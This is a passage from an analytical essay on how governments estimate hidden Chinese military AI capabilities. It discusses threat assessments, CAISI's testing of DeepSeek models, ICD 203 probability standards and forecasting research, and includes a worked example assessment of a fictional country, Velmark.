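| China aims to displace the United States as AI leader by 2030 | Intention | None | None |
| China will try to depend less on the United States for chips and AI | Intention | "Likely" | None |

"Most capable competitor" is a ranking and doesn't specify what Chinese systems can do. The 2030 goal is easier to check, because the Chinese government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by then. But the AI claims don't cover what the PLA has or might be hiding. A reader could agree with every line of the table while believing that the PLA has a secret frontier model, or that it has only chatbots it downloaded.

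The agencies are more definite about other subjects. They forecast that missiles threatening the American homeland will increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They also offer policymakers more information in a classified setting, so they may have an unpublished estimate of hidden Chinese AI.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also pointed out that the assessment skips disinformation. An article in The National Interest (2026) praised its analysis of cyber threats but said it lacked firm judgments on specific cyber operations already under way. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed a set structure of priorities. The space a topic receives is therefore poor evidence of how likely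 the danger is.

The Pentagon also has to report to Congress every year on the Chinese military. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the latest report's statement that China held exercises in 2024 to practise striking American forces in the Pacific, a claim other observers could check. It also quotes the report's judgement that the American homeland is "increasingly vulnerable", which depends partly on assumptions about how a war would go.

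Some European services are clearer about how sure they are. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) labels as a worst case the possibility that Russia and China will each be ready for a regional war within a few years. It also says it is "highly unlikely" that China could yet invade Taiwan successfully, which is a judgement of capability with a stated probability. It is vaguer on AI, mainly suggesting that China could use it in drone warfare. The Norwegian Intelligence Service's *Focus 2026* (2026) states conditions that would change some of its forecasts. For example, it predicts that Russian covert operations in Europe will become more frequent and more serious if relations get worse.

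The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes how officers asked DeepSeek about subjects such as Russia's war in Ukraine. About 80 per cent of one answer consisted of official Chinese talking points, although the question had not mentioned China. This is good evidence of censorship. The service went further and concluded, without giving a probability, that Beijing aims to spread a distorted world view in the West. A company that was only obeying China's domestic censorship law could have produced the same answers, but the service did not consider that explanation.

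In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an assessment of how AI would affect cyber threats up to 2027, in which each probability term stood for a defined range. China does not publish a comparable estimate of American military AI. Its white papers set out official policy, so outsiders must infer what Chinese analysts believe from journals, such as those that discuss the threat to China's missiles.

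### What government tests can establish

An estimate based on testing a model is better supported than one based on its developer's claims. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of about two months.

The difference came mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI committed to its nine tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained its model on those two. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a well-known mathematics test, the scores were 97 and 100. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check that it was running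 the model properly.

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have answered questions of different difficulty:

chance of solving a task = 1 / [1 + exp(difficulty − capability)]

It then converted capability to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 12.5 times DeepSeek's odds, so it would solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time.

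That single number gives equal weight to five fields, including mathematics and natural science, so a general worried about hackers should look at the cyber score instead. GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the cyber challenges and DeepSeek an estimated 32 per cent. CAISI used a standard agent program and a fixed budget for each task. A military unit with more time and money could probably get better results from the same model, so the scores are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

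CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models. If China would have allowed DeepSeek to publish V4 Pro whether or not the PLA had a secret frontier model, the test score would be the same in both cases and should not change anyone's estimate of whether the secret model exists. The score is much more useful for estimating what the PLA could do with V4 Pro.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026. The reports found consistently weak safeguards. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Weak safeguards help criminals more than they help an army, which could remove the safeguards anyway.

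Slow publication is another problem. CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) says the Commerce Department had released only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. It proposes that the department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each model's release and a report on China's AI industry twice a year. The Department of Energy would run a classified programme to test Chinese models for dangerous uses.

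CNAS also wants these assessments to concentrate on what a Chinese model can do rather than how far it trails an American one. This is sensible, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if an American model is better. The 72-hour deadline is harder to defend, because three days may be enough for automated tests but probably not for finding out what a skilled team could achieve with the model. The department could publish a provisional result and correct it later, though corrections tend to get less attention than the first headlines.

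### Six practices and the evidence for them

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, requires American intelligence analysts to state their assumptions, explain what follows if those turn out to be wrong, and consider other explanations. The directive contains no evidence that these requirements make estimates more accurate, and researchers have tested only some of the practices.

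An analyst who uses **competing hypotheses** lists the plausible explanations and checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The PLA visits to Zhipu, for instance, fit several explanations about equally well, so they do little to show which is true. In 2018 the psychologists Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported an experiment with British intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned a formal version of this method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of an untrained group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging across analysts helped far more, cutting the error by about 61 per cent. The experiment used only one artificial problem, so its findings are not conclusive.

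**Probability words** are risky without numbers. In 1951 American estimators called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the work, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he meant about a 65 per cent chance, then found that colleagues who had agreed to the phrase meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent. When 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers later put numbers on such words, they largely agreed about "likely" but not about "possible", which worst-case inference depends on.

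ICD 203 gives each term a range.

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix "likely" with "probably" must include a note that the two mean the same thing. The 2026 threat assessment mixes them without such a note. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome.

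There is fairly good evidence that exact numbers would be better still. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded a very large set of numerical forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into seven bands like these. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. A separate study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts found that the analysts' probabilities matched events well, though they were often less sure than they should have been. But those forecasts concerned events that people could later observe. Nobody has a comparable record for hidden programmes, whose existence may never be confirmed.

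Confidence is separate from probability. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but have low confidence in a 50 per cent estimate that a rival has a secret laboratory, because one good source could change that estimate a lot. ICD 203 bans stating a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, since readers mix them up. Confidence levels have not worked very well. Agencies have disagreed about what they mean, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. A sentence explaining why the estimate might change would be more useful than the label.

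Recorded dissent shows readers that agencies disagree, but the dissenter may be wrong. The Energy Department's specialists were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, while the Air Force was wrong to insist on a higher count of Soviet missiles in 1961. A dissent is most useful if it identifies the assumption behind the disagreement, because someone may then be able to check it.

An **outside challenge team** can look for mistakes that the original analysts have stopped noticing. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people produced more original ideas after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone who had been told to play devil's advocate. The experiments didn't measure whether those ideas were accurate. Team B shows the risk of a government picking challengers for their conclusions, but a well-chosen team can also be wrong. In 2011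 American officials estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan at anywhere from about 40 to 95 per cent. The lowest estimate came from a team asked to challenge the case, and he was there. One event can't show whose estimate was best, but it shows that a challenge team isn't automatically closer to the truth.

**Indicators** are observations that analysts agree in advance would change their estimate. They make it harder to explain away bad news afterwards, though there is little direct evidence that they improve accuracy. A good indicator must be much more common if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Poor ones can do harm. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began a worldwide watch for signs of a Western nuclear attack, and told its officers to look for things like lights burning late in government offices, which are common in peacetime.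 Some officers sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them.

### One page of a fictional assessment

Suppose a government's analysts want to know whether Velmark, an invented country with a strong AI industry, has a hidden military AI programme. They consider three explanations, only one of which can be true. Velmark may have no large hidden programme. It may be secretly using public models throughout its armed forces without training a frontier model. Or it may have a secret frontier project, whatever else it is doing.

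The analysts have two main pieces of evidence. Velmark's army has published tenders for running public models on closed networks, and a search for large undeclared sites has found nothing. For each explanation, the analysts estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be, then multiply the two estimates.

| | No large hidden programme | Secret use of public models | Secret frontier project |
|---|---|---|---|
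| Starting probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of such tenders | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the search finds nothing | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Share of the total | 11% | 74% | 15% |

The tenders lower the chance that there is no large programme, but only the search helps to distinguish between the other two explanations. The tenders don't, because an army with a secret frontier project would probably still want chatbots in its offices. The analysts round the resulting probabilities to the nearest 5 per cent and write the following page.

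**Velmark: hidden military AI**

*Judgement.* Velmark is likely (75 per cent) to be secretly using public models in its armed forces without training a frontier model of its own.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No large hidden programme | 10% | No confirmed deliveries | Army tenders for public models | Delivery records from many units would almost rule it out |
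| Secret use of public models | 75% | The tenders, and tests showing that the models can do the work | No confirmed use in operations | Proof that the tenders led only to short trials would lower it |
| Secret frontier project | 15% | Enough untraced chips for a large training run | The search found no large site | An unexplained site drawing 140 megawatts day and night would raise it to about 64% |

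*Confidence.* The analysts have low confidence in their estimate for the secret frontier project. Nobody has measured how often the search would find one.

*Main assumption.* The search would find half of all such projects.

*Dissent.* Air force analysts think it would find only a fifth, because Velmark has many old mines with good power supplies. They put the chance of a secret frontier project at 22 per cent.

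*Next review.* In six months, or as soon as one of the listed observations occurs.

**Recommended hedge (from the defence ministry, not the analysts):** Repair known flaws in command networks, and practise operating without them.

The 64 per cent figure is based on the assumption that analysts would see such a site in 30 per cent of countries with a secret frontier project and in 3 per cent of countries without one, where it might be a bitcoin mine.

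The numbers are also more precise than the words. On the ICD 203 scale, the first and third hypotheses are both "very unlikely", although the analysts think the third is 1.5 times as likely as the first.

Listing the hedge separately from the estimate lets a minister accept one and reject the other. It also shows when the dissent affects the decision. With the earlier thresholds of 10 per cent for a hedge, or 20 per cent for one that provokes an expensive response, the ministry should repair its networks whichever analysts are right. A new offensive weapon that would alarm Velmark is worth buying only if the air force is right, so before buying one the ministry should find out how well the search works in mines.

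### How an assessment can still mislead

A **selective leak** can mislead people without containing anything false. If analysts think a secret frontier project in Velmark is "very unlikely" but "cannot rule out" one, an official who wants a larger budget could give a newspaper only the second phrase, and one who wants a trade deal could give it only the first. In September 2002 American officials told the New York Times that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Vice-President Dick Cheney cited the newspaper's report on television the day it was published. Specialists who doubted the claim could not easily reply, because the details were classified. Publishing the whole page with the sources removed makes this kind of leak less effective.

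A minister, an armed service or a company that sells weapons may press analysts to find a threat. Analysts can also feel this pressure without an order, if they notice which reports help a career. ICD 203 forbids them to shape a judgement to suit a policy and provides an ombudsman to hear complaints, but most analysts have to complain within their own agency first.

Analysts can also come under pressure to support or contradict a government's stated policy on any subject. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies. The council had recently contradicted the White House about links between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang. Her office said the two had politicised intelligence. Whatever the reason, analysts working on other countries could have taken the dismissals as a warning.

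Secrecy protects sources, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. When the House committees reported "moderate confidence" that the PLA had a channel to Zhipu, readers could not tell how much stronger the undisclosed evidence was than the visits themselves. The same problem occurs inside a government if the people who could spot an error are not allowed to see the source. A government can give a few independent experts full access and let them publish whether the evidence supports the stated probability, even if they can't reveal the evidence itself.

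Reassuring conclusions need as much scrutiny as alarming ones. In September 2025, NIST released CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, which reported that the company's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates". By the following May, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests. Even when it was accurate, the first result covered only published models and gave no reason to relax about unpublished ones. Officials can make the same mistake with the page on Velmark if they read "very unlikely" as "no", since at 15 per cent they would be wrong about one time in seven.
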